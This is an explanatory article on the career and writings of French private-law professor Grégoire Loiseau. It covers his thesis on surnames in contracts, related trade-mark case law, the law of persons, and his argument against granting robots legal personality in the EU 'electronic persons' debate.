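# Grégoire Loiseau: career and works of a French private-law professor

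## Who is Grégoire Loiseau, and what posts has Loiseau held?

Grégoire Loiseau is a French legal scholar and professor of private law at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. His doctoral work was in civil law, the part of French law that deals with persons, property, contracts and the family, and he has since written widely on employment law and digital technology. He has also worked at the law firm CMS Francis Lefebvre since 2025. The firm's English-language biography, *Grégoire Loiseau*, is the fullest public account of his career and lists artificial intelligence among his specialities.

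Readers interested in AI mostly come across Loiseau through the French debate over whether a robot could ever be a legal person, or through *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, a collective volume on AI law that Loiseau co-edited and that reached its second edition in 2022. The robot debate is hard to understand without some older civil law, because it depends on who or what can hold rights, a question French lawyers were arguing about long before anyone built a robot.

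### Persons and things in French law

Private law governs relations between private parties and includes family, contract, property and employment law. French universities put criminal law in the same department, so the discipline's official name is "private law and criminal sciences".

The law of persons is the branch of civil law on who counts as a person, how the law identifies that person (by a name, for instance) and how it protects body and personality. Its central concept is legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. French law grants this capacity to human beings (natural persons) and to legal entities (*personnes morales*) such as companies and associations. A legal entity need not resemble a business. For example, in the title of a 2023 article listed by CMS Francis Lefebvre, Loiseau calls the *comité social et économique*, the elected staff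 committee inside a French company, a legal entity that can go to court.

Anything that is not a person is a thing, which can be the object of rights but cannot hold them. A company can own a van, insure it and owe damages after an accident, but the van can do none of this, so anyone it injures has to claim against a person. Animals are harder to fit into this division. Since 2015 the French Civil Code has described them as living beings endowed with sentience, yet it still applies the rules on property to them, subject to the laws that protect them. The jurist W. Dross, quoted in a property-law textbook from Ellipses, describes a hierarchy in which things lie outside persons and the law deals with them only through the relations persons have with them.

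French lawyers draw a related distinction between patrimonial rights, which have a money value, and extra-patrimonial rights, such as the right to private life, which belong to a person as such and have no price. *La distinction du patrimonial et de l'extra-patrimonial et l'analyse économique du droit* (2022) describes the boundary between things and persons as one that "seems" uncrossable, and says a professor would not forgive even a beginner for crossing it. In this traditional view, a person's attributes are innate, inviolable and impossible to transfer. Yet people do sign contracts over their names and photographs, and Loiseau's first book is about contracts of that kind.

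### How France makes a law professor

The French route to a professorship is unusual enough that English descriptions of Loiseau's career have garbled it. As Perrouin-Verbe and Fulli-Lemaire (2020) explain in *Career Paths into Legal Academia in France*, it starts with a doctorate. Candidates who hope to stay in academia traditionally choose a broad, even abstract subject and often spend much more than three years on it, because so much of what follows depends on the thesis.

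After that there are two permanent ranks, both in the civil service: *maître de conférences*, which corresponds roughly to a lecturer or an assistant or associate professor, and full professor. In 2019 French universities had about 1,200 *maîtres de conférences* and about 600 full professors in private law. The main way to become a full professor is to pass the *agrégation*, a national competition, and someone who passes it is called an *agrégé*. (The separate competitions that recruit secondary-school teachers are also called *agrégations*.) The private-law competition takes place every other year before a jury of seven: five professors of private law, a professor of public law or legal history, and a judge from the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for private law. In 2019, 26 of the 196 candidates passed.

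Candidates sit four oral tests over an academic year. The first is a discussion of the candidate's own research, normally the thesis. For the second, the candidate has eight hours in a library to prepare a half-hour commentary on a judgment, a legal provision or a piece of legal writing. Failing either test ends the attempt. For the third and most famous test, the candidate receives a subject, usually a single word ("Resilience" and "Change" both came up in 2019), and has twenty-four hours to prepare a forty-five-minute lecture that touches on every relevant part of private and criminal law. A team of colleagues, now between fifteen and thirty-five of them, helps with the preparation. The candidate, who has usually not slept, then answers questions for fifteen minutes. The last test is another eight-hour exercise in the library, this time in the candidate's own field.

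The winners choose their universities in order of rank, and the universities have no say. A French presidential decree then makes the appointments official, as the *Décret du 25 août 2015 portant nomination et titularisation* (2015) did for that year's private-law winners. The competition still exists. The ministry of higher education opened registration for the 2025 round with its *Arrêté 16 décembre 2024 fixant les modalités d'inscription* (2024).

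Perrouin-Verbe and Fulli-Lemaire note that the competition forces people who have spent years on one subject to become generalists again. It also speeds up careers, since winners are typically in their early to mid-thirties and a few have written only an unpublished thesis. The need to be a generalist partly explains why Loiseau's writing ranges across surnames, debts, staff committees and algorithms. An *agrégé* in private law can move between these subjects without leaving the discipline, though they look like separate specialisms to an outsider.

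### From the thesis to Paris 1

Loiseau took a doctorate at Paris 1 in 1995. LGDJ published the thesis in 1997 as *Le nom objet d'un contrat*, a 542-page book on the name as the object of a contract. Neither the library record for the book nor the law-firm biographies identify the thesis supervisor.

Loiseau passed the *agrégation* in private law and criminal sciences in 1997. The CMS Francis Lefebvre page gives the year as "1197", an obvious typo, since the same page dates his position in the law faculties from 1997. The private-law rounds of the competition in 2015, 2019 and 2025 were also held in odd years, which is consistent with 1997. The order setting out the four tests dates from 1986, so he probably took tests similar to those described above, though later amendments may have changed the details.

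The page also wrongly describes Loiseau as "an associate professor at the Faculty of Law since 1997". In English that suggests the lower of the two permanent ranks, and it is almost certainly a mistranslation of *agrégé*. French sources leave little doubt that he is a full professor. *Questions à Grégoire Loiseau (Sorbonne)* (2018), from the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the French government and parliament, gives his title as *professeur des universités*, meaning full professor. The employment-law journal Bulletin Joly Travail (2025) also calls him "professeur". In English, Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas lists him as "Professor (université Paris 1)", and the law firm Flichy Grangé as "Agrégé and Professor". His post is a professorship rather than a chair, because French law faculties have no system of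 chairs.

Loiseau's career between 1997 and 2003 is less clear. He has taught at Paris 1 since 2003, according to CMS Francis Lefebvre. A new *agrégé* normally goes straight to a professorship at one of the universities still available when their turn comes, and can later transfer. Loiseau therefore most likely held his first professorship elsewhere before moving to Paris, but neither firm's biography mentions an earlier university.

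Loiseau has made a career at Paris 1, which dates from 1971. Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2025) reports nearly 45,000 students a year on 25 sites in and around Paris, and describes itself as the leading French university in the humanities and social sciences. It is separate from Sorbonne Université, although both use the Sorbonne name.

### University offices

Loiseau has held senior offices at this university as well as teaching there. According to Flichy Grangé, he was director of the law UFR and the university's vice-president for studies and university life before he joined the firm.

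A UFR (*unité de formation et de recherche*) is the French legal term for a faculty. Its elected council chooses a director from the teaching staff for a five-year term, renewable once. The director is in effect the dean, responsible for courses, budgets and staffing. CESE refers to Loiseau as a former director of the École de droit de la Sorbonne, the Paris 1 law school, which is most likely the same office under another name. CESE's employment section interviewed him for its work on young people and the future of work and published the interview on 12 December 2018, so his directorship had ended by then. Its start date is unknown.

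The vice-presidency has no published dates either, but its title suggests that Loiseau's term began before a 2013 reform. Until then, every French university had a council for studies and university life, which advised on courses, student guidance and the conditions in which students live and work. A vice-president usually led its business. The reform replaced the council with a commission of a slightly different name, and Loiseau's title matches the older council. This is only a guess, though, because universities do keep using old titles.

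Flichy Grangé also lists him as co-director of a research master's degree in employment law and director of a professional one, in continuing education, for employment-law specialists. The research degree is the usual route to a doctorate, while the professional degree trains future and current practitioners. CMS Francis Lefebvre mentions only his directorship of the *Master 2 Professionnel Juristes de droit social*, which looks like the professional degree. (*Droit social* covers both employment and social-security law.) The director of such a degree typically selects the students, sets the programme and finds practitioners to teach on it. The role also lets an employment lawyer get to know a large share of the profession's next generation.

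Loiseau is also a mediator for Paris 1. Neither biography describes the rules of that office, but the equivalent post at Sorbonne Université, which has had a mediator since 2018, gives a fair idea of the job. According to Sorbonne University's *Mediator* page, staff, students, apprentices and trainees there can turn to the mediator, for instance over a dispute with the institution that the responsible department has failed to resolve. People still trying to enrol cannot. The mediator has no power to decide anything. In its activity report for 2025, Sorbonne Université (2026) contrasts the role with arbitration and explains that a mediator lowers tensions and helps people find their own solution.

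Loiseau was scientific co-director of the journal *Cahiers sociaux* when Flichy Grangé wrote its biography of him, and by March 2025 he shared the scientific direction of *Bulletin Joly Travail* with Gilles Auzero of the University of Bordeaux. He coordinated a set of articles on AI and work for that month's issue. He also writes regular columns for other journals. CMS Francis Lefebvre lists five, including a monthly column on contracts and liability in a review of electronic commerce and an annual one on personality rights, which protect things such as a person's name, image and private life.

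### Law firms

French civil servants cannot normally take a second job in the private sector, but academics may practise a liberal profession that follows from what they teach, so law professors may practise law. They can register with the bar without attending the professional school required of other lawyers. Perrouin-Verbe and Fulli-Lemaire report that many academics take up such work, some as partners in established firms and others as consultants or arbitrators. They have time for it because the statutory teaching load is 128 hours of lectures a year.

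Loiseau's first known firm is Flichy Grangé, which specialises in employment law. The firm's undated page describes his practice as covering all of employment law, but doesn't give the year he arrived or his exact status. It also mentions a book he co-wrote on company health and safety committees. That book won a prize in 2015, so the page can hardly be much older than that.

He moved to CMS Francis Lefebvre, the French member of the international CMS network, in 2025 as "of counsel". Firms use this title for an experienced lawyer who has a lasting connection with them but is neither a partner nor an ordinary associate. A professor in this role tends to give opinions on difficult points and support the colleagues who run the cases. The same page also calls him "Head of Social Policy", which is probably a literal translation of a French title that uses *social* in the sense of *droit social*,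 rather than a reference to welfare policy.

According to Legal 500, a directory of law firms, the firm's employment team advises leading French and international clients on individual and collective litigation, relations with staff representatives and collective bargaining. Much of Loiseau's recent writing covers the same subjects, so he comments on the law while working for a firm that advises clients on it. This is common in France and done openly, but it is useful to know when reading his work on what employers may do with AI.

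The CMS biography, which lists publications into 2025, is the latest evidence of Loiseau's current posts. According to it, he still teaches at Paris 1, runs the professional master's degree and acts as a mediator, in addition to working at the law firm.

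## What has Loiseau written on persons and contracts?

Loiseau's civil-law writing began with a thesis on surnames and later covered the human body, debts and contracts in general. Much of it is available only in print or behind paywalls, and other scholars tend to cite it without summarising it, so the court cases he has worked on are easier to follow than his arguments about them.

### A thesis on surnames

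Loiseau's thesis, *Le nom objet d'un contrat* ("The name as object of a contract"), came out in LGDJ's Bibliothèque de droit privé, a series made up largely of theses. The object of a contract is what the contract is about, such as the van in the sale of a van. Treating a name as one posed a problem when Loiseau was writing, because the Civil Code allowed only things "in commerce" to be the object of an agreement, and French lawyers did not traditionally count a surname among them.

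A surname identifies a person within a family and to the state. French law treats it as inalienable, so its bearer cannot transfer it, and as imprescriptible, so nobody loses it by not using it. Both rules stem from the distinction between patrimonial and extra-patrimonial rights, which, according to *La distinction du patrimonial et de l'extra-patrimonial et l'analyse économique du droit*, allows French law to place the person above property in every situation. A surname that could be sold would fall on the patrimonial side of that distinction.

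But people do business under their own names, and a well-known name attracts customers. Companies buy such names, license them and register them as trade marks. In his thesis, Loiseau asks what kind of contract a company can make for a name if that name is part of a person.

It is hard to establish from other people's work how Loiseau reconciled contracts over the use of a surname with the rule that a surname is inalienable. Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade, a Toulouse law scholar who has written a book on business names, cites his thesis for one practical point. In *Le nom de famille à l'épreuve du droit des affaires* (2008), she explains that founders rarely sign a separate document about the use of their name, but that one setting out what the company may do with it makes each side's rights clear and reduces disputes. This advice does not answer the question, and it would be unwise to read an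 answer into his thesis from later case law.

### The Bordas judgment

The leading case is ten years older than the thesis. Pierre Bordas helped found the publishing company that took his surname, and signed its statutes, the document that sets out a company's name and rules. He later left and sued to stop the company from using the name. According to Mendoza-Caminade (2005), in *Déceptivité d'une marque patronymique*, earlier case law had allowed people who left a company to take the right to use their name with them, so he had some reason for hope.

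The commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation decided in the company's favour on 12 March 1985. It kept the principle that a surname is inalienable and imprescriptible, but held that this does not rule out an agreement on the commercial use of the name. Bordas could therefore let a company trade under his name, although he could not have given his surname to another person by contract.

There was no detailed contract about the name, but the signature on the statutes was enough, because a founder who signs statutes containing his or her surname tacitly consents to the company's using it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the company then has the exclusive right to use the surname as its company name, with no time limit. A founder who wants the name back on leaving has to say so at the start.

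French lawyers call the reasoning behind this the theory of detachment. The name separates from the person who bears it and becomes a sign that the company owns. The surname's inalienability is then no obstacle, because the surname and the company name are two different things with the same spelling.

Companies have tried to extend the theory. In a case before the Cour de cassation that Dalloz Actualité (2017) published, the fashion company Christian Lacroix defended an authorisation that the designer had given in 1987 with no end date. An appeal court had held the authorisation void because French law forbids perpetual commitments. The company replied that the designer had performed his commitment instantly, when the name separated from him, so no continuing promise remained. This was the company's argument rather than a ruling, but it shows that an authorisation's validity could depend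 on the metaphor of a name separating from its bearer.

### What a founder can still control

Bordas was about a company name. For years afterwards, the courts assumed that founders who had agreed to the use of their name as a company name had also agreed to every other use of it, including as a trade mark. The difference matters commercially because a company name identifies the business, while a trade mark goes on the goods.

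Loiseau wrote a note in the *Recueil Dalloz*, a leading French law review, on the Cour de cassation's judgment of 6 May 2003 in a case about the chef Alain Ducasse. The court held that a founder who consents to a company using his or her surname in its name does not thereby allow it to register the surname as a trade mark for the same goods or services. The company also needs the founder's agreement to the registration, or a waiver of his or her financial rights in the name. Mendoza-Caminade lists Loiseau's note among a dozen commentaries on the judgment but does not report his view of it.

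Five years later the court removed much of this protection. A builder in south-west France had traded under his surname since 1966 and gave it to a company in 1971. He sold the company his original business in 1976, including its trade name and shop sign, and sold all the shares in 1979. The company then registered the surname as a trade mark, and he sued in 2002. He also argued that the company had lost the right to the name by dropping it temporarily when it changed to a legal form that required a partner's name. The court rejected this argument because his authorisation had survived the change of form.

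On the trade marks, the appeal court had sided with the builder because he was already well known throughout the Aquitaine region by 1971. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision. It held that the Ducasse rule protects only founders whose names, like Ducasse's, were well known throughout France before they lent them to the company, so the builder's regional reputation was not enough.

Mendoza-Caminade calls the consequences harsh. Hardly any founder is nationally famous before founding a company, so for nearly everyone silence now counts as permission, as it did under Bordas. She still prefers this outcome, because otherwise two direct competitors could own different commercial versions of one surname. Her argument is a good one for businesses, and it also shows how far the case law had moved from the law of persons. Everyone has the same personal attachment to their surname, famous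 or not, so a fame test can only measure the name's commercial value.

Founders who have sold their trade marks outright are in an even weaker position. In 1991 the designer Inès de la Fressange assigned the marks based on her name to the company Inès de la Fressange, which agreed to employ her. It dismissed her in 1999, and the courts later found that it had no valid reason. In December 2004 the Paris appeal court revoked the marks because customers might think she was still designing the products. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision on 31 January 2006. It applied the ordinary sales-law rule that sellers guarantee the buyer undisturbed possession and so cannot sue to take back what they have sold. Mendoza-Caminade (2006), in *Le cédant de droits de marque n'est pas recevable en une action*, welcomed the result, partly because de la Fressange was using the fame she had sold to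 attack the sale. But Mendoza-Caminade pointed out that the court had decided only that de la Fressange could not sue, not whether the marks were misleading, and that a competitor might still raise the point.

The designer Jean-Charles de Castelbajac has since reopened the question by seeking the revocation of trade marks made up of his name, owned by the company PMJC, after he had stopped working on its products. According to the judgment published by INPI (2024), the French industrial property office, the appeal court held that the seller's guarantee did not block his claim, because he was complaining about the company's own wrongdoing and not simply about his absence from the design work. The Cour de cassation referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. McDowall (2026), in *Case analysis*, recalls that the EU court had held earlier, in *Emanuel*, that a mark does not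 automatically become deceptive when the person it names leaves the business.

On 18 December 2025 the European court added a qualification. According to the summary in IPPT's *PMJC v Jean-Charles de Castelbajac* (2025), EU law allows a court to revoke such a mark if the owner uses it in a way that makes the public believe the designer is still involved. Designers who have sold their names therefore cannot object merely because they have left, but they may have a case if the buyer pretends they are still involved. This fits poorly with detachment, which treats the link between the name and the human being as already broken.

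### *Le droit des personnes*

Loiseau's textbook *Le droit des personnes*, published by Ellipses, covers what French law attaches to a person besides a surname. The second edition came out in 2020. CMS Francis Lefebvre lists no later edition, although its list of his books runs to 2025.

According to a publisher's description that very likely belongs to this edition, though it names no author, the book is aimed at readers from undergraduates to candidates for the bar and judicial examinations. The description contrasts the original Civil Code of 1804, which dealt only with people's public existence, with the modern law of persons, which also protects human beings as such and gives everyone equal rights to respect for their body and personality. It also discusses the pressure on this protection from people who want to dispose of their own bodies or make money from their own personalities.

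French law resists some of these demands. Under rules dating from the 1994 bioethics laws, the body is inviolable and its parts cannot be sold, though a living donor may give a kidney to a relative. Personality rights are more flexible. A model can be paid for a photograph, and Loiseau's thesis deals with the same kind of agreement about names.

The hardest cases concern the beginning and end of life, which the description calls "black holes" in the law. Legal personality begins at birth if the child is born alive and viable. An unborn child is therefore not yet a person, but the law can treat it as already born when that benefits it, for instance so that it can inherit from a father who dies during the pregnancy. Death ends legal personality, and since French law has only two categories, persons and things, the body ought then to be a thing.

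### The "Our Body" exhibition

The Cour de cassation had to deal with that conclusion in 2010, in a case about the touring exhibition *Our Body, à corps ouvert*. The exhibition, which had been a success around the world, displayed real human corpses, skinned and arranged in everyday poses. The bodies came from Hong Kong, and the textbook *Droit civil* describes both their origin and the consent of the deceased as doubtful.

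The Paris appeal court ruled against the exhibition on 30 April 2009, and the Cour de cassation upheld its closure on 16 September 2010. The Cour de cassation relied on article 16-1-1 of the Civil Code, which a law on funerals had introduced in December 2008. The article requires people to treat the remains of the dead, including ashes, with "respect, dignity and decency". The court held that exhibiting corpses for commercial purposes breaches this duty. On that reasoning, the exhibition would have been unlawful even with proof of consent.

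Loiseau's note on the judgment appeared in the *Recueil Dalloz*. *Droit civil* cites the note without reporting his view, but it is easy to see why the case would interest him. A corpse has no rights, because there is no longer anyone to hold them, so it can't own property or sue the organisers. Yet because it used to be a person, nobody may treat it the way an owner may treat a van. The law has to protect it through duties on the living.

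The dispute continued over the exhibition's insurance contract. In 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld its annulment, although the parties had signed it before the 2008 law. The court reasoned that respect for the human body after death was already a principle of public policy, which the new article had only put into writing. In November 2023, however, the court's full assembly held that human dignity is not enough on its own to justify restricting freedom of expression. That case concerned an art exhibition of shocking imaginary letters from parents to their children. The rule on corpses has a firmer basis because it rests on a specific duty towards human remains.

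Ten years earlier, Loiseau had approached the same boundary by studying things. *Typologie des choses hors du commerce* (Loiseau, 2000) classifies the things that are "outside commerce", meaning those that people may not freely make contracts about. Being a thing does not automatically make something saleable, so French lawyers can restrict what people do with an object without having to call it a person.

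The 2015 law on animals similarly left them under the rules on property. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament called the reform purely symbolic, though useful for bringing the Civil Code closer to the rural and criminal codes. The description of *Le droit des personnes* lists animals and robots among the candidates for legal personality.

### The Ghestin treatise

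The other half of Loiseau's civil-law work is about obligations, the legal ties by which one person owes something to another. Jacques Ghestin, who had written the *Recueil Dalloz* note on Bordas in 1985, directed a *Traité de droit civil*, a multi-volume treatise published by LGDJ. Unlike a student textbook, such a treatise is meant to set out a whole area of law in detail, with the case law, the competing theories and the authors' own positions, so that judges and lawyers can look up unusual problems. It has no binding force, and its influence depends on whether courts and other scholars find it convincing.

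Loiseau wrote *Le régime des créances et des dettes* (2005) with Ghestin and Marc Billiau. A *créance* is a claim to be paid, and a *dette* is the debtor's side of the same relationship. The volume is about what can happen to that relationship after it arises, whether from a contract or an accident. Suppose a garage owes a supplier €10,000. The supplier may want to sell the claim to a bank, and the garage may want to deduct €4,000 that the supplier owes it. If two partners took on the debt together, the supplier will want to know whether it can demand the full amount from the richer one.

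*La formation du contrat* (2013), by Ghestin, Loiseau and Yves-Marie Serinet, deals with how a contract comes into being. The first of its two volumes covers the notion of a contract and the parties' consent, including mistake, fraud and duress. The second covers the object and the "cause" of a contract (roughly, the reason for entering into it) and what happens when a contract is void. The insurance for "Our Body" failed because the courts found its cause unlawful. The title of Loiseau's thesis refers to the object requirement.

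The three authors signed the work jointly, so attributing a particular passage to Loiseau alone would be risky. The dates also matter, because a major reform of French contract law took effect on 1 October 2016. It dropped "cause" as a separate condition of validity and rewrote the rules on claims and debts. The treatise is still useful for older contracts, which generally remain under the old rules, and for understanding what the reform changed.

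### Regular columns

Loiseau covers newer law mainly in columns. In a French law journal, a column, or *chronique*, is a regular survey in which a specialist selects and comments on the important recent judgments and legislation in a field. These surveys matter more in France than they might elsewhere because the Cour de cassation gives such brief reasons for its decisions. In the de la Fressange case, the court gave its reason for overturning the appeal court in a single sentence, while Mendoza-Caminade's note on the decision runs to several pages.

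CMS Francis Lefebvre lists five columns by Loiseau. Two cover the same subjects as the Ghestin volumes and appear in the general edition of the law weekly *La Semaine Juridique* (JCP G). The one on contract law appears twice a year, and the one on the rules on claims and debts appears once a year. He also has a column on personality rights in *Légipresse*, a media-law journal, and one on contracts and liability in *Communication Commerce électronique*. The fifth, in the *Revue des contrats*, is about the employment contract, a subject that employment lawyers cover in most French journals.

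## How did Loiseau come to write on robots and AI, and what is the argument?

Loiseau's earliest known article on robots is "Du robot en droit à un droit des robots" ("From the robot in law to a law of robots"), written with Matthieu Bourgeois. It appeared in JCP G in November 2014, seventeen years after his thesis on surnames. In February 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of making some robots legal persons. Loiseau attacked the idea in the same journal in 2018, in "La personnalité juridique des robots : une monstruosité juridique" ("The legal personality of robots: a legal monstrosity"). He does not seem to have explained in print why he took up the subject.

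### The 2014 article

French lawyers were already discussing robots by then. The Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan had founded a technology-law firm in 1978 and published the first treatise on computer law in 1981, according to La Semaine Juridique's *Alain Bensoussan, l'avocat 3.0* (2013). The journal profiled him because he was opening a robot-law department. In 2014 he founded an association for robot law, as Archimag's *Intelligence artificielle* (2016) reports, and he wanted robots to have their own legal personality.

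Loiseau and Bourgeois's article is behind a paywall, so it is harder to establish what they wanted. The most informative reference to it is a footnote in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?* (2024) by Pierre-Emmanuel Audit, a *maître de conférences* at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. The footnote points to five paragraphs on contracts made through a robot. If a household robot orders more coffee when it is running out, for example, the seller needs to know who has agreed to pay.

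Audit suggests that lawmakers could at most write special rules for such dealings, as they have for electronic contracts. He sees no reason to make the robot a person so that it can act as its owner's agent, since nobody has felt the need to do this for a vending machine. The law of agency exists to attribute an agent's acts to the person represented, so it would be odd to create a new person only to attribute its acts to someone else.

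This is Audit's reasoning, and Loiseau and Bourgeois may not have shared it. Their title suggests an interest in special rules for robots, but robots could have special rules and still be things in law. There is no good basis for saying that Loiseau already rejected robot personality in 2014, or that he later changed his mind.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, but its section on liability is mostly about compensation. Parliament accepted that manufacturers, owners and users could already be liable for damage by robots. It worried about robots that learn from their own experience and behave in ways nobody could foresee, because a victim might then be unable to identify anyone who had to pay.

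Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so it asked the Commission to consider six options. The first five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could then have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament said this status might also apply to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

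The resolution did not create the status, and it specified that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. Before the vote, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee had called robot personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Opposition continued in March 2018, when Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create an electronic person. The letter disputed the assumption that it would be impossible to hold humans liable for autonomous robots, and traced that assumption to science fiction (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

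### "A legal monstrosity"

Loiseau's 2018 article (JCP G, no. 597) is also behind a paywall. The fullest open account of it is *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité* (2018), a short commentary by Frédéric Rouvière, a professor at Aix-Marseille, in a quarterly review of civil law. Rouvière is sympathetic to Loiseau and summarises the argument in one paragraph. He slightly overstates the resolution when he writes that Parliament "recommends" giving robots legal personality.

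In Rouvière's account, Loiseau begins by objecting that a robot with legal personality would be both a person and a thing, a contradiction in French law, which separates the two. A shop could buy the robot, and the robot could in principle sue the shop. Loiseau thinks the contradiction remains even if the personality is purely technical, a tool for handling liability that doesn't imply robots resemble people. Slama, in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, quotes his warning that such personality would drag us into a "schizophrenic spiral".

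At least one proposal has this problem. The Swiss lawyers Métille and Guyot argue in *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots* (2015) that the robot should become a new kind of legal subject with rights and obligations, but they insist that people must still be able to own it.

Still, the law can make a thing a person despite the contradiction. Rouvière himself mentions a Hindu idol that went to court to recover property, and an Indian court that in 2017 recognised a river as a living person with fundamental rights. Loiseau's objection is stronger as a claim about what this would do to French law, which relies throughout on the division between persons and things. Rouvière adds that everybody knows a human being is speaking for the idol, whereas robots imitate human actions. People might therefore stop treating a robot's legal personality as a fiction.

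Loiseau then argues that robots don't need legal personality, because the rules on defective products and on liability for things already cover the damage they cause. From this he concludes that the real aim of granting it is ideological, namely to raise robots to a form of humanity. He sees the same trend in the fundamental rights that legal entities have obtained and in the promotion of animals as "sentient beings". He also links it to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He fears a new hierarchy in which the law ranks persons by how technologically perfect they are.

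The conclusion about motives does not follow. People can propose an unnecessary legal device because they have misjudged the existing law, and Parliament listed electronic personality among several ways to compensate victims. The charge fits some individual supporters better. Bensoussan's law firm, which publishes much of his writing on robots, put out an article with a section headed "legal personality, a natural right of robots" (Lexing, 2018), a claim that goes well beyond a technique for paying damages.

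Loiseau's fear is more convincing as a prediction about effects. Rouvière thinks that legal categories tend to make what they declare real, so a law calling robots persons would give lawyers a new starting point for analogies. Robots might eventually claim a right to careful maintenance and a reasonable working life. Audit similarly expects that a humanoid robot's legal personality would acquire elements of human personality over time, even if lawyers resisted. Neither can point to a case involving robots, but the legal treatment of companies offers some support. Companies have legal personality largely for practical reasons, but they can now claim damages for harm to their reputation.

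### A robot injures a passer-by

The claim that existing law is sufficient is easiest to test on a hypothetical case. A robot that greets customers rolls out of a shop and knocks over a passer-by, who breaks her wrist and suffers a €20,000 loss.

Under current French law, she can first claim against the shop. The custodian of a thing, meaning whoever has its use, direction and control, is liable for the damage it does. She does not have to prove that the shop was careless, and the shop cannot escape liability merely by proving that it took care. It would need to show something like an external cause that it could neither foresee nor avoid.

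She can also claim against the manufacturer under the rules on defective products (articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, according to The Legal 500's *France Product Liability*). She must prove her damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between them, but again need not prove fault. Like Loiseau, Guegan (2016) starts from these two sets of rules in *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique*, a Toulouse doctoral thesis, before turning to a possible "robotic personality".

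Both defendants can use the robot's autonomy in their defence. The shop may say that it did not control a machine that chose its own route, and the manufacturer may say that the robot left the factory in good order and learned the dangerous behaviour later. Métille and Guyot regard such difficulties as a reason for a new status. But they are writing about Swiss law, and the closest rule they find for the owner is the one on animals, under which keepers escape liability if they prove that they supervised the animal properly. The general French rule on things is much better for the victim. Its weak point is the requirement of "control", though a court could reasonably hold that a shop keeps control of a robot it chooses to put among the public.

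If the robot were a legal person, the passer-by would sue it, and a human representative would defend the case. The robot could pay only with money somebody had given it or insurance somebody had bought. Métille and Guyot would limit its liability to the amount of its insurance. If the shop had insured it for €15,000, the passer-by would be €5,000 short.

If she can recover the rest from the shop, the robot's legal personality has added little more than another defendant, but if she can't, it has shifted part of the shop's risk to her. Parliament probably would not have accepted this result for a broken wrist, because its resolution opposed limiting compensation for harm other than property damage solely because a non-human agent caused it.

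She does gain an easily identified defendant, which could matter if the shop, the manufacturer and a software supplier all blame one another. But a register and compulsory insurance would achieve the same thing, so Loiseau has the stronger argument on this example. Drivers already have to insure their cars, and that did not require making the car a legal person.

### Bensoussan's comparison with companies

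In *Les robots ont-ils une personnalité?*, a magazine column from early 2013, Bensoussan starts from the fact that French law already has persons who are not human. He points out that companies and associations can own assets, open bank accounts and go to court. Their status interests him because each is more than the sum of the people involved in it.

He developed this into a fairly detailed scheme. According to *Faut-il des lois pour nous protéger des robots?* (L'Express, 2015), every autonomous robot would have to be registered and insured, and would have a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative. French social-security numbers begin with 1 for men and 2 for women, and one article on Lexing's website suggests 3 for robots. Another Lexing article compares the robot's assets to a company's share capital.

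The comparison with legal entities refutes the view that only human beings can be legal persons. Lexing (2017) presents these entities as proof that nothing in principle prevents robots from having legal personality, and denies that the aim is to make intelligent machines the equals of humans. Loiseau could hardly deny that legal entities can be persons, since he has written about a staff committee as one.

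It is less successful at showing that robots need the status. A company lets people pool their money and act under one name, and it can earn the money to pay its debts. A shop's robot has no members, and any money it earns would ordinarily go to the shop. Audit also observes that recognising a legal person means recognising that it has interests to defend, and it is hard to say what those would be for a machine that greets customers. Bensoussan could reply that a company may have a single shareholder who uses it mainly to limit risk. But a business that wants to separate a robot's risks from its other assets can already set up a company to own the robot.

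Bensoussan (2018) returned to the subject after the resolution and argued that the law should match a robot's status to its real abilities and social role. This argument differs from the one about companies, which do not have to show any abilities to obtain legal personality, and it makes the dispute depend on what robots can do.

Serge Slama, a law professor in Grenoble, develops that side of the case much further. He notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 describes human beings as endowed with reason and conscience, and asks what should happen if one day they are not the only ones. He assumes that androids will eventually be able to govern themselves, but admits that nobody knows whether they will. Xavier Bioy, whom he discusses at length, thinks that artificial intelligence will never have the will of its own that a legal subject needs.

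Loiseau's point about existing liability rules doesn't answer Slama, because it deals with who pays a victim, while Slama is asking what humans might owe to a conscious machine. Audit's middle position seems sensible: legal personality for robots is not justified now or in the near future, but lawyers should not exclude it forever.

### What the EU did next

The EU institutions soon dropped the idea of electronic persons. An expert group advising the Commission concluded that legal personality for robots was unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*, published before the group's presentation to Parliament's legal committee.

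The European Parliament itself took the same view on 20 October 2020, stating in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It reasoned, much as Nevejans did, that damage by AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. Where victims cannot trace the damage to a particular human decision, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

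Parliament asked for a regulation on operators, meaning those who exercise some control over a system's risks. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable without fault and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be presumed at fault unless they proved that they had taken proper care. The shop in the example would most likely be an operator. If its robot was not on the high-risk list, the passer-by might do worse under this scheme than under the French rule on things.

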